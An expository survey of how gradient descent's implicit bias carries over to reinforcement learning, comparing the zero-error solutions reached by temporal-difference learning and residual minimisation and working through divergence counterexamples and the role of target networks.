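# Implicit bias of gradient-based training in reinforcement learning

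## Implicit bias and temporal-difference learning

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It matters most for overparameterised models, which have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. Such a neural network usually has infinitely many weight settings with zero training error. Many of them predict badly on new inputs, yet gradient descent tends to end at ones that predict well. In supervised learning, theorists have tied this behaviour to small weight norms, low rank and flat regions of the loss. Reinforcement learning trains similar networks with similar optimisers, but on targets that the network partly produces itself and on data that change as the agent learns. It is much less clear how far the supervised results hold there.

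An implicit bias is not necessarily beneficial. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that defining the bias as "whatever generalises" explains nothing, so a theory has to describe it without using test data. Researchers usually do this by finding an implicit regulariser, a function $R(w)$ of the weights such that training on the loss $L$ behaves like minimising $L + R$, even though nobody added $R$ to the loss. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate such functions from real networks by checking which candidate penalty best accounts for the gap between the weight updates and the loss gradient. They note that rigorous theory mostly covers simple settings, such as linear or shallow networks.

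### Value functions and bootstrapped targets

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and lands in a next state $s'$, whose probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ sets the probability of each action in each state. The value function is the expected sum of future rewards under that policy, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

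$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Since the return from $s$ is one reward plus the discounted return from the next state $s'$, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$. For example, suppose a chain has two states, where A always leads to B with no reward and B ends the episode with a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are $V(B) = 1$ and $V(A) = 0.9$.

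Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. A model with weights $w$ outputs $V_w(s)$, and after each observed step the learner computes the TD error $\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)$. The part $r + \gamma V_w(s')$ is the bootstrapped target, so called because it contains the learner's own estimate. With step size $\eta$, there are two ways to use the error:

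$$\text{semi-gradient:}\qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla V_w(s)$$

$$\text{residual gradient:}\qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\big(\nabla V_w(s) - \gamma \nabla V_w(s')\big)$$

TD learning normally means the semi-gradient rule, which treats the target as a constant when differentiating. The residual gradient differentiates through the target as well, which makes it true gradient descent on the squared Bellman error. If the next state is random, an unbiased version needs two independent draws of $s'$. Suppose each state in the chain has its own weight, and $V(B)$ is already at 1 while $V(A)$ is still 0. The step from A to B then has $\delta = 0.9$. The semi-gradient rule raises $V(A)$ by $0.9\eta$ and leaves $V(B)$ unchanged. The residual gradient makes the same change to $V(A)$ but also lowers $V(B)$ by $0.81\eta$, away from its correct value, because this too reduces $\delta$.

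Q-learning uses semi-gradient updates to learn the Q-function of the best policy, with the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a')$. Deep versions usually add a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the learner draws random batches, and a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that computes the targets so that they change more slowly. An online learner keeps collecting data with its changing policy, while offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset. In the offline setting, the maximum in the target can select an out-of-sample action, one that does not appear with that state in the dataset, and no observed reward will correct the value the network gives it. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's own weights by gradient ascent on expected reward.

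### What gradient descent prefers in supervised learning

In linear regression, the simplest case, many weight vectors fit the data exactly when there are fewer examples than weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights move only in directions spanned by those inputs and can reach only one exact solution. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives its closed form, $w_* = X(X^\top X)^{-1}y$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Step size and batch size do not affect which solution training reaches.

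When many solutions fit the data exactly, the starting point and the algorithm determine which one training reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues use a dataset with a single input $(1,2)$ and the label 1, so any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. Every gradient points along $(1,2)$, so gradient descent from $(0,0)$ stays on the line $(c, 2c)$ and stops at $(0.2, 0.4)$. This solution has norm about 0.45, while $(1,0)$, which also fits exactly, has norm 1. Starting from $(1,1)$, gradient descent stops at $(0.6, 0.2)$ instead. From the same starting point, mirror descent with an entropy potential, which in effect takes its steps in the logarithms of the weights, reaches $(0.5, 0.25)$. For a new input $(1,0)$, the three solutions predict 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and the data don't determine which is right.

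Classification needs a different statement, because on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly the logistic loss has no finite minimum and the weights grow for ever. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the contrast, regression has exact solutions at finite weights, infinitely many of them when the weights outnumber the examples, while separable classification has none, so that only the direction in which the weights grow is meaningful. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for smooth decreasing losses with an exponential tail, and a small enough fixed step size,

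$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w^\top x_n \ge 1 \ \text{for all } n .$$

Here $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. Because the loss has an exponential tail, only the examples nearest the boundary contribute meaningfully to the gradient late in training, so they determine its direction. The direction converges very slowly. On almost all datasets its error shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of steps, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Lyu and Li later extended the result to homogeneous deep networks and, as the position paper *Position* (2026) recounts, saw margins keep growing in image classifiers during training. Value learning mostly uses squared errors, so it is closer to regression than to classification.

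For nonlinear networks, noise in the labels gives one of the sharpest results. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add fresh, independent, zero-mean noise to each label at each step of stochastic gradient descent on a squared loss. For a model $h$ with bounded derivatives up to third order, a zero-error solution attracts the training process only if it is a local minimum, among zero-error solutions, of

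$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_w h(x_i, w)\|^2 .$$

Without label noise, training stops at the first zero-error point it reaches, because every example's gradient is zero there. With noise, the weights keep fluctuating and slowly drift towards regions where the outputs are less sensitive to those fluctuations. In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues recovered a rank-5, 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise, but test error fell to zero only with noise, and took much longer.

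Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, strengthened this from a local statement to a global one. For smooth models, training that starts near a low-loss point reaches, within a polynomial number of steps, the neighbourhood of an approximate stationary point of $L + \lambda R$. The strength is $\lambda = \eta\sigma^2/B$, with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $B$ the batch size. Their regulariser is

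$$R(w) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\log\!\Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L(w)\Big) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac14\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 L(w) \quad\text{as } \eta \to 0 ,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At zero error the trace of the Hessian equals the mean squared gradient norm of Blanc and colleagues, so for small steps the two penalties agree up to a constant. Larger steps penalise the largest eigenvalues more than in proportion.

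For example, suppose the model is a single hidden unit, $v\max(0, wx)$, trained on $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Any positive pair with $vw = 1$ fits the data. Among these pairs, the penalty $v^2 + w^2$ is smallest at $v = w = 1$, so label noise pushes the weights towards equal values. But all these pairs give the same function, so the bias doesn't affect predictions here.

Low rank is another preference for simplicity, and it comes from the shape of the model with no help from noise. Write a matrix as a product of $N$ factors, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, and train the factors to match some of its entries. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) from a balanced start, Arora and colleagues showed that each singular value $\sigma_r$ of the product, with singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$, obeys

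$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\,(\sigma_r^2)^{1-1/N}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top \big\rangle ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of $W$. Large singular values move fast and small ones hardly at all, more so at greater depth. From a start near zero the result is a few large singular values and many tiny ones.

Gunasekar and others conjectured in 2017 that this process minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample, along with evidence that training is greedy and fits the best matrix of rank 1, then moves to rank 2, and so on until it fits the data. When the whole matrix is observed and training starts from a small multiple $\alpha$ of the identity, the component with eigenvalue $\mu$ becomes large at a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu)$.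 A component with eigenvalue 4 therefore takes about a quarter as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1. Arora and colleagues suspect that no single norm captures such behaviour, so the search for an implicit regulariser may fail even in supervised learning.

The last of these results concerns step size. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and a flat minimum has low sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, start from a one-dimensional quadratic with second derivative $a$. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta a$, so the iterates oscillate and diverge if $a > 2/\eta$. For a quadratic in many dimensions, the same holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian. When they trained real networks with full-batch gradient descent,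 they found that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers at or just above that value while the loss falls unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. When they reduced the step size during training, sharpness immediately began rising again towards the new threshold.

The sharpness threshold depends on the optimiser. With Polyak momentum $\beta$ it is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ at the common setting of 0.9. Sharpness does not plateau in this way under mini-batch training, and it rises less in wider networks. Later theory explains why training does not diverge. Oscillation along the sharpest direction produces, through higher-order terms of the loss, a slow drift towards lower sharpness, as *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises. For the hidden unit above, sharpness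 at zero error is $v^2 + w^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$, where sharpness is 2, but not at $w = 10$, $v = 0.1$, where it is about 100.

### Flat minima and generalisation in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. Many others do, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) splits their case into two hypotheses. The first is that flat minima, which tolerate perturbed weights, generalise better. The second is that gradient descent finds flat minima because they take up more volume. The claim that training finds flat minima is better supported than the claim that they generalise better. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, defend the flat-minima account on the grounds that mini-batch noise typically holds training at lower sharpness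 than full-batch descent does, and that this noise is strongest along the sharpest directions. But they add that the bias towards lower sharpness can reverse when label noise is uneven across directions.

Rescaling is the oldest problem for the link between sharpness and generalisation. In a network with ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no prediction. But it does change the curvature, which rises from 2 to about 100 in the hidden-unit example, and a large enough factor can make the same function arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues made this argument in 2017. It refutes raw sharpness as a measure of how well a function generalises, but does not affect the theorems about label noise or step size, because gradient descent is also sensitive to such rescaling.

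Researchers responded with flatness measures that are unaffected by rescaling, and for a time these seemed to restore the link between flatness and generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied two such measures to image classifiers of three architectures. Weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to seek flat regions, often led to both sharper minima and better test performance. Among networks with no added regularisation, however, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance. A correlation found within one training recipe may therefore vanish or reverse across recipes, which is a problem for comparing value-learning methods by their sharpness.

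Theoretical results also show that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a smooth convex problem in which, with probability at least one half, a flat minimum of the training loss generalises poorly while a sharp one generalises optimally. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study two-layer ReLU networks at minima with sharpness at most $2/\eta$, which are exactly the minima where gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle. With $n$ examples in $d$ input dimensions, the gap between training and test error goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than about $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 45 times as much data.

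Liang and colleagues attribute this to neural shattering, in which units with large weights each activate on only a few inputs, fitting those points while adding little to the average curvature. A network can therefore have low sharpness but a large norm, even though low sharpness and small norm go together in many textbook cases. In one of their simulations, training with a large step size gave a mean squared error of about 1.1, compared to 0.055 with an explicit penalty on squared weights.

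Kwag and colleagues examined the question for separate groups of examples. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and, once it reached the edge of stability, split the run in two and halved the step size in one branch. The branch that stayed at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, and typical and borderline ones more slowly. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew. If that holds more widely, the benefit of a sharpness constraint depends on the data. Low sharpness in a value network is then evidence that training could settle at that solution, but only weak evidence that the network's estimates carry over to other states.

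### What blocks a direct transfer

The semi-gradient update is generally not the gradient of any fixed loss. In the chain of states A and B, it changes $V(A)$ in proportion to $0.9\,V(B) - V(A)$ and $V(B)$ in proportion to $1 - V(B)$. The coefficient of $V(B)$ in the first update is 0.9, and the coefficient of $V(A)$ in the second is 0. If both updates were slopes of a single loss, these coefficients would be equal, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The derivation of the $2/\eta$ threshold assumes a symmetric Hessian, but the matrix that governs small disturbances of TD need not be symmetric. The method of Rudoler and colleagues also starts from a loss gradient, with which it compares the updates. Even for linear models, the solution TD reaches has to be derived from its own fixed-point equations.

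The target also changes with the weights. A target network keeps it fixed for a period, during which the problem is ordinary regression, but the next period starts from the resulting weights and uses them to compute new labels. The three exact solutions above predicted 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for the unseen input $(1,0)$. In supervised learning, that disagreement matters only at test time. In TD learning, if $(1,0)$ describes the next state in some transition and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first two solutions give training targets of $r + 0.18$ and $r + 0.54$. The implicit bias of one period therefore affects the training targets of the next, and the dataset contains nothing to correct it for out-of-sample actions. Random next states also make the target noisy, but the size of that noise depends on the current value estimates, whereas Blanc and colleagues assume constant variance, so the implicit regulariser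 for noisy TD has to be derived separately.

Finally, the data depend on the policy. The supervised theorems assume a fixed dataset and long training. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only $1/\log t$, and the drift under label noise occurs mostly after the training error is near zero. An online agent may replace much of its data before either effect becomes large. Two value networks that agree on every stored transition can still rank an untried action differently, which can lead their agents to act differently and then learn from different data. Offline reinforcement learning removes this feedback but keeps the bootstrapped target and an update that is not the gradient of a loss. By contrast, policy-gradient methods climb a fixed objective, expected reward, and can do without bootstrapping, but their data change with every policy update.

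## Which zero-error solution TD reaches

Linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends at the smallest weight vector that fits the data. *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) derives an equally exact result for linear value functions. If a value model has more weights than the dataset has distinct states, infinitely many weight vectors usually satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition. When TD and the residual gradient converge, both reach one of these zero-error solutions, but generally not the same one.

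### How the fixed points follow from the updates

Suppose the value of a state is $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed feature vector with $d$ entries, and the dataset contains transitions out of $k < d$ distinct states. The rows of the matrix $M$ are the features of these states, which we take to be linearly independent. The rows of $N$ are the average features of the states that followed them, and $R$ lists their rewards. A weight vector has zero Bellman error when

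$$Mw = R + \gamma N w ,$$

which is $k$ equations in $d$ unknowns. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of how often each state appears in the data.

Residual minimisation is the residual gradient applied to these averages:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(M-\gamma N)^\top D\,\big[(M-\gamma N)w - R\big].$$

This is ordinary linear regression with inputs $M - \gamma N$ and labels $R$. Starting from zero, the weights stay in the row space of $M-\gamma N$ (the set of all combinations of its rows), so they converge to the minimum-norm solution

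$$w_{\mathrm{RM}} = (M-\gamma N)^\dagger R ,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. Xiao and colleagues prove this for step sizes up to $1/(1+\gamma)^2$, provided that no feature vector is longer than 1.

TD drops the $\gamma N$ from the first factor:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, M^\top D\,\big[R + \gamma N w - M w\big].$$

Every change in the weights is now a combination of the rows of $M$, the features of states whose own values TD has updated. From a zero start, the weights therefore stay in the row space of $M$, and the fitted values $v = Mw$ determine them completely through $w = M^\dagger v$. The predictions for the next states are then $Nw = NM^\dagger v = Wv$, with $W = NM^\dagger$. This "core matrix" writes each next state's features as a combination of the features in $M$ and drops any part that lies outside their span. The zero-error condition becomes $v = R + \gamma W v$. If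 $I - \gamma W$ is invertible, it has one solution, and

$$w_{\mathrm{TD}} = M^\dagger (I-\gamma W)^{-1} R .$$

Fitted value iteration computes a target for every state, fits the targets exactly with the smallest possible weights, and then recomputes them. Its fitted values follow $v_{t+1} = R + \gamma W v_t$. If they converge, they converge to the same solution as TD.

Residual minimisation finds the smallest $\|w\|$ among all weights with $Mw = R + \gamma Nw$. TD and fitted value iteration solve the same problem with the added constraint that $w$ lies in the row space of $M$. When $I-\gamma W$ is invertible, only one zero-error solution lies in that space, so the constraint alone determines the solution. TD therefore finds the smallest weights that reproduce its own fitted values, but not the smallest weights with zero error. This is a weaker property than the one known from regression.

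The two methods agree whenever the features of every next state lie in the span of the features in $M$, because $M - \gamma N = (I-\gamma W)M$ then has the same row space as $M$. Any disagreement therefore comes from transitions into feature directions that no update has trained. There are no such directions if the data cover every state-action pair and the average next-state features are exact. Thomas (2022) notes in *On the role of overparameterization in off-policy Temporal Difference learning* that, in that case, an overparameterised TD learner that converges reaches the true values. Offline Q-learning is at the other extreme, since its targets can contain out-of-sample actions with new features.

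### One transition, two answers

The smallest case in which the methods reach different solutions has one recorded transition and two weights. The state $s$ has features $(1, 0)$, the next state $s'$ has features $(0.5, 0.5)$, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.8$. Any weights that satisfy $0.6w_1 - 0.4w_2 = 1$ have zero Bellman error.

TD can only change the first weight, because the second feature of $s$ is 0. Projecting $(0.5, 0.5)$ onto $(1, 0)$ gives $W = 0.5$, so $v = 1/(1 - 0.8 \times 0.5) = 1.667$. Residual minimisation moves along $M-\gamma N = (0.6, -0.4)$ and stops at $(0.6, -0.4)/0.52$. The negative second weight lowers the prediction for $s'$, so the value of $s$ has to rise less. The table also shows the results of starting from $(0, 1)$.

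| Start | Method | Final weights | Value of $s$ | Value of $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | TD | $(1.667,\ 0)$ | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| $(0,0)$ | Residual minimisation | $(1.154,\ -0.769)$ | 1.154 | 0.192 |
| $(0,1)$ | TD | $(2.333,\ 1)$ | 2.333 | 1.667 |
| $(0,1)$ | Residual minimisation | $(1.615,\ -0.077)$ | 1.615 | 0.769 |

All four rows satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. Starting from zero weights, TD reaches a solution with norm 1.667 and residual minimisation reaches one with norm 1.387, so TD does not minimise the norm over all zero-error solutions. TD's solution also depends on the starting weights, because TD never changes the second weight and its initial value feeds into the target for $s$ throughout training.

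Which answer is better depends on what happens after $s'$, and the dataset contains no transition out of it. If $s'$ yields no further reward, the true values are 1 and 0, and residual minimisation is closer. If every later step gives a reward of 1 forever, both true values are 5, and TD is closer. Xiao and colleagues favour TD because, they argue, the states a learner needs predictions for tend to resemble the rows of $M$ more than the differences $M - \gamma N$. This is plausible for typical states but unproved. Their error bound for the TD solution, which assumes $\|W\| \le 1$, has one main term for sampling error and one for the part of the best weights that lies outside the row space of $M$. More visits to the same states shrink only the sampling term.

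*A Worst-Case Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, an older analysis of linear methods, is consistent with this. It makes no statistical assumptions about the sequence of observations, and suggests that residual gradient may produce smaller TD errors, while TD is more likely to produce smaller prediction errors. In the overparameterised case both methods can drive the TD errors to zero, so the remaining difference is in their predictions.

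The formula for $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ also suggests a way to reach TD's solution by true gradient descent. Xiao and colleagues project each next state's features onto the row space of $M$ before computing the target. In the example, this replaces $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $(0.5, 0)$, and the residual gradient then converges to $(1.667, 0)$. Because the method runs gradient descent on a fixed squared loss, it converges with a small enough step size even where TD does not.

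### When the iteration diverges

TD can also move away from a zero-error solution. Let the features be $(0.5, 0)$ for $s$ and $(1, 0)$ for $s'$, with the same reward and discount. Then $W = 2$, so fitted value iteration multiplies its last estimate by $1.6$ and adds 1. Starting from zero, the value of $s$ goes 1, 2.6, 5.16, 9.26 and keeps growing without limit. TD also diverges, because each update changes the first weight by $0.5\eta(1 + 0.3w_1)$, which is positive when $w_1$ starts at zero and increases as $w_1$ grows. A smaller step size only delays the divergence.

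Residual minimisation converges to a zero-error solution at $w_1 = -3.33$, and the formula for $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ gives the same point. This solution assigns a value of $-1.67$ to a state that has just produced a reward of $+1$, and $-3.33$ to the state after it. Stability therefore does not guarantee a sensible answer, and Xiao and colleagues warn that the solution's prediction error can be arbitrarily large when $W$ is large.

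They put the boundary at $\|W\| = 1/\gamma$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. According to their theorems, TD with a small enough step and fitted value iteration both converge when $\|W\|$ is below this boundary, and each fails from at least one starting point when $\|W\|$ is at or above it. A small counterexample shows that the claim about failure is wrong for matrices larger than one by one.

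Take two observed states, $A$ with features $(1,0,0)$ and $B$ with features $(0, 0.5, 0)$. State $A$ gives no reward and leads to a third state $C$ with features $(0,1,0)$, twice those of $B$. State $B$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\| = 2 > \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25, \qquad W^2 = 0 .$$

Fitted value iteration finishes in two rounds from every start, although the theorem implies that it fails from some start. The first round sets the value of $B$ to 1, which sets the second weight to 2 and the value of $C$ to 2. The second round sets the value of $A$ to $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. TD also converges. If $A$ and $B$ appear equally often, the matrix that governs the error in the fitted values has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.125, so any step size below 4 works.

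The norm of $W$ is the most that a vector can grow in one application of $W$, but convergence depends on repeated application. After $t$ further rounds, the influence of the starting point is multiplied by $(\gamma W)^t$, which shrinks to zero exactly when the spectral radius of $W$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below $1/\gamma$. The spectral radius never exceeds the norm, so a small enough norm is sufficient for fitted value iteration to converge. The proof by Xiao and colleagues establishes only that sufficiency. In the counterexample the spectral radius is 0, so the iteration converges. In the diverging example $W$ is the number 2, so the norm and the spectral radius are both 2.

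A small norm does not even guarantee that TD converges, because the frequencies in $D$ also matter. Suppose $A$ has features $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$, $B$ has features $(1, 0, 0)$, each leads to the other, and 99% of the transitions start from $A$. The matrix $W$ swaps the two states, so its norm and spectral radius are both 1, and each round of fitted value iteration multiplies the error by 0.8. TD still diverges at every step size, as long as the rewards are not all zero. An update that raises the value of $A$ through the first weight raises the value of $B$ ten times as much, which in turn raises the target for $A$. Updates at $B$ counteract this, but they make up only 1% of the data. Weighted by frequency, updates at $A$ raise the first weight by about 0.069 per unit of that weight, while updates at $B$ lower it by only 0.009.

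Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on the earlier paper, supply the missing condition in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*. They restate the theorem for TD with the additional requirement that $I - \eta(M-\gamma N)M^\top D$ have a spectral radius below 1. The only easily checked way they found to guarantee this is to have orthonormal features and equally frequent states, but orthonormal features rule out any generalisation between states.

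The features and the sampling determine how often the requirement fails in practice. Thomas studied random features, uniform sampling, and transitions that form a well-connected random graph. With $\rho$ weights per state-action pair and $\rho \ge 1/\gamma^2$, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the TD matrix, after scaling, approaches $(1-\gamma)(\rho - 1/\gamma)$. This is positive, so small steps converge. As $\rho$ grows, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue tends to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is comparable to the ratio when each state-action pair has its own weight. This exact result doesn't cover uneven sampling, which Thomas could only approximate.

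### What a target network changes

If a target network refreshes its copy of the weights every $m$ updates, $m = 1$ gives TD and a large $m$ approaches fitted value iteration. Che and colleagues prove that in the overparameterised linear case a long enough period removes the extra spectral-radius condition. If some submultiplicative norm of $W$ is at most 1, there is a step size and a minimum period beyond which the method converges from zero to the same $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ as before. (A norm is submultiplicative if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.)

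In the example where 99% of the data come from $A$, training with a step size of 1 still diverges with 200 updates per period but converges with 300, because the longer period lets the rare updates at $B$ take effect before the targets change. The general formula of Che and colleagues gives a safe period of about 670 updates. No target network prevents divergence on the single transition with $W = 2$, since even complete regression diverges there.

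The result requires both overparameterisation and a target network. Che and colleagues illustrate the underparameterised case with two states that share one weight and have features 1 and 2. Both states lead to the second, and all rewards are zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$, if exactly one third of the data come from the first state, the expected update is zero at every weight, so learning stays wherever it starts. If the share is larger, the weight grows without limit, however rarely the targets change. Overparameterisation alone is not enough either. Che and colleagues tested TD on Baird's counterexample, a classic problem on which it diverges, using more features than states and sampling the states uniformly. TD still diverged, and its error grew by a factor of about 1.12 per iteration. With a target network, the error was multiplied by $1 - 0.0038$ per iteration, which halves it in about 180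 iterations. With residual minimisation, the factor was $1 - 0.000019$, and halving the error takes about 36,000 iterations.

The condition on $W$ limits how far the model can extrapolate when it computes targets. Che and colleagues show that complete trajectories satisfy it, because every state-action pair in a target, except the last in each trajectory, also appears as a training example. They treat a final state as leading back to itself with zero reward. Importance weights, which correct for the difference between the data-collecting policy and the one under evaluation, must be normalised for this to work. In a four-room grid world, training diverged with ordinary importance weights but reached zero Bellman error with normalised ones. A similar theorem covers Q-learning if the maximum in the target runs only over actions that the dataset contains for that state, which excludes the out-of-sample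 actions for which bootstrapped values are least reliable.

In all these theorems the target network affects whether and how fast the weights reach a fixed point, but not where it is. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact reason. They write all the methods as

$$w \leftarrow w + P\,\big[M^\top D R - M^\top D (M-\gamma N)\,w\big],$$

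where $P$ is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the update. For TD, $P = \eta I$. For a target network with $m$ updates,

$$P = \eta\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(I-\eta M^\top D M)^i ,$$

and for fitted iteration $P$ is the inverse of $M^\top D M$ when that inverse exists. An invertible $P$ leaves the solutions of the equation in brackets unchanged but can make the iteration converge or diverge. Wu and colleagues conclude that convergence of TD does not imply convergence of fitted iteration, nor the reverse. They also prove that when features are linearly dependent, as they must be when weights outnumber state-action pairs, more updates per target can cause divergence unless the step size shrinks. Che and colleagues promise only that some suitable step size exists, so a longer period is not automatically safer at a fixed step size.

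Two works from 2026 find that using a target network does not change TD's fixed point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows this for projected fixed points, where the model cannot satisfy every Bellman constraint. It adds that target networks do not fix the linear off-policy cases in which the underlying operator fails to contract. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) covers noisy updates. It assumes that with the target fixed, each update shrinks distances between weights by a factor $q < 1$, and that moving the target moves the update by less than $1 - q$ times as much. Under a slightly stronger version of these assumptions that allows for noise, neither the fixed point nor the bound on the remaining error depends on how often the target changes. For linear values, $q < 1$ requires every direction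 in weight space to appear in the data. Overparameterised models violate this, so the theorem could apply at most to the part of the weights that training can reach.

Other accounts give the target network a larger role. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023), Fellows, Smith and Whiteson argue that it offsets poor conditioning of the TD update's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the weights. They prove convergence for nonlinear models under regularity conditions and a well-tuned refresh rate. In *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022), Piché, Thomas and colleagues describe the target network as an inflexible, non-convex implicit regulariser, and they obtained better performance by replacing it with an explicit convex penalty on the learned function. These accounts can be consistent with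 an unchanged fixed point in the linear case, because a nonlinear network may have several solutions that attract training, and a different path can lead to a different one.

Explicit regularisation, however, moves the fixed point. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) combines a target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on squared weights, and obtains convergence to a regularised TD solution. Che and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a solution can predict less accurately than setting all weights to zero. They avoid the penalty by using enough weights to satisfy the Bellman constraints exactly.

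### From the linear theory to control tasks

Xiao and colleagues turned their linear analysis into two penalties for deep networks, treating the last hidden layer as the features and the output weights as $w$. The first is $\|w - \Pi_M w\|$, where $\Pi_M$ projects onto the row space of the features in the current batch. It penalises the component of the output weights outside the span of the features, which is the only difference between residual minimisation and TD in the linear theory. The second is $\|\beta I - M^\top D M\|$, where $\beta$ is a tunable scale. It pushes the features towards being orthogonal, to keep $W$ small without differentiating through a pseudoinverse.

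They tested both on four control tasks, using fixed datasets from randomly initialised policies to remove the effects of exploration. The datasets held 10,000 transitions, or 1,000 for Pendulum, and the results are averages over 100 runs. On Acrobot and Reacher, the penalties eliminated the gap between residual minimisation and TD. On Pendulum and Cartpole, they improved TD significantly and residual minimisation modestly. TD's solution was not always better, since residual minimisation without penalties already outperformed TD on Cartpole.

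These experiments support the linear explanation only in part, because Xiao and colleagues tuned the strengths of both penalties separately for each task and method. The clearest support comes from Reacher, where the tuned residual method used only the penalty on out-of-span weights and matched TD. On Acrobot, the residual method used both penalties, so the gain may have come from better features. Tuned TD also used the out-of-span penalty on three of the four tasks. Under the linear theory, TD should not need this penalty when its weights start at zero, but deep networks start from random weights and their features change during training.

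### Stability can choose between solutions

For a linear value function and a fixed policy, every zero-error solution has the same update matrix. TD is therefore either stable around all of them or unstable around all of them, and the starting point and the row space determine which one it reaches. Q-learning adds a maximum over actions. The maximizing actions can differ between solutions, which can give the solutions different update matrices, so TD can be stable around one zero-error solution and unstable around another.
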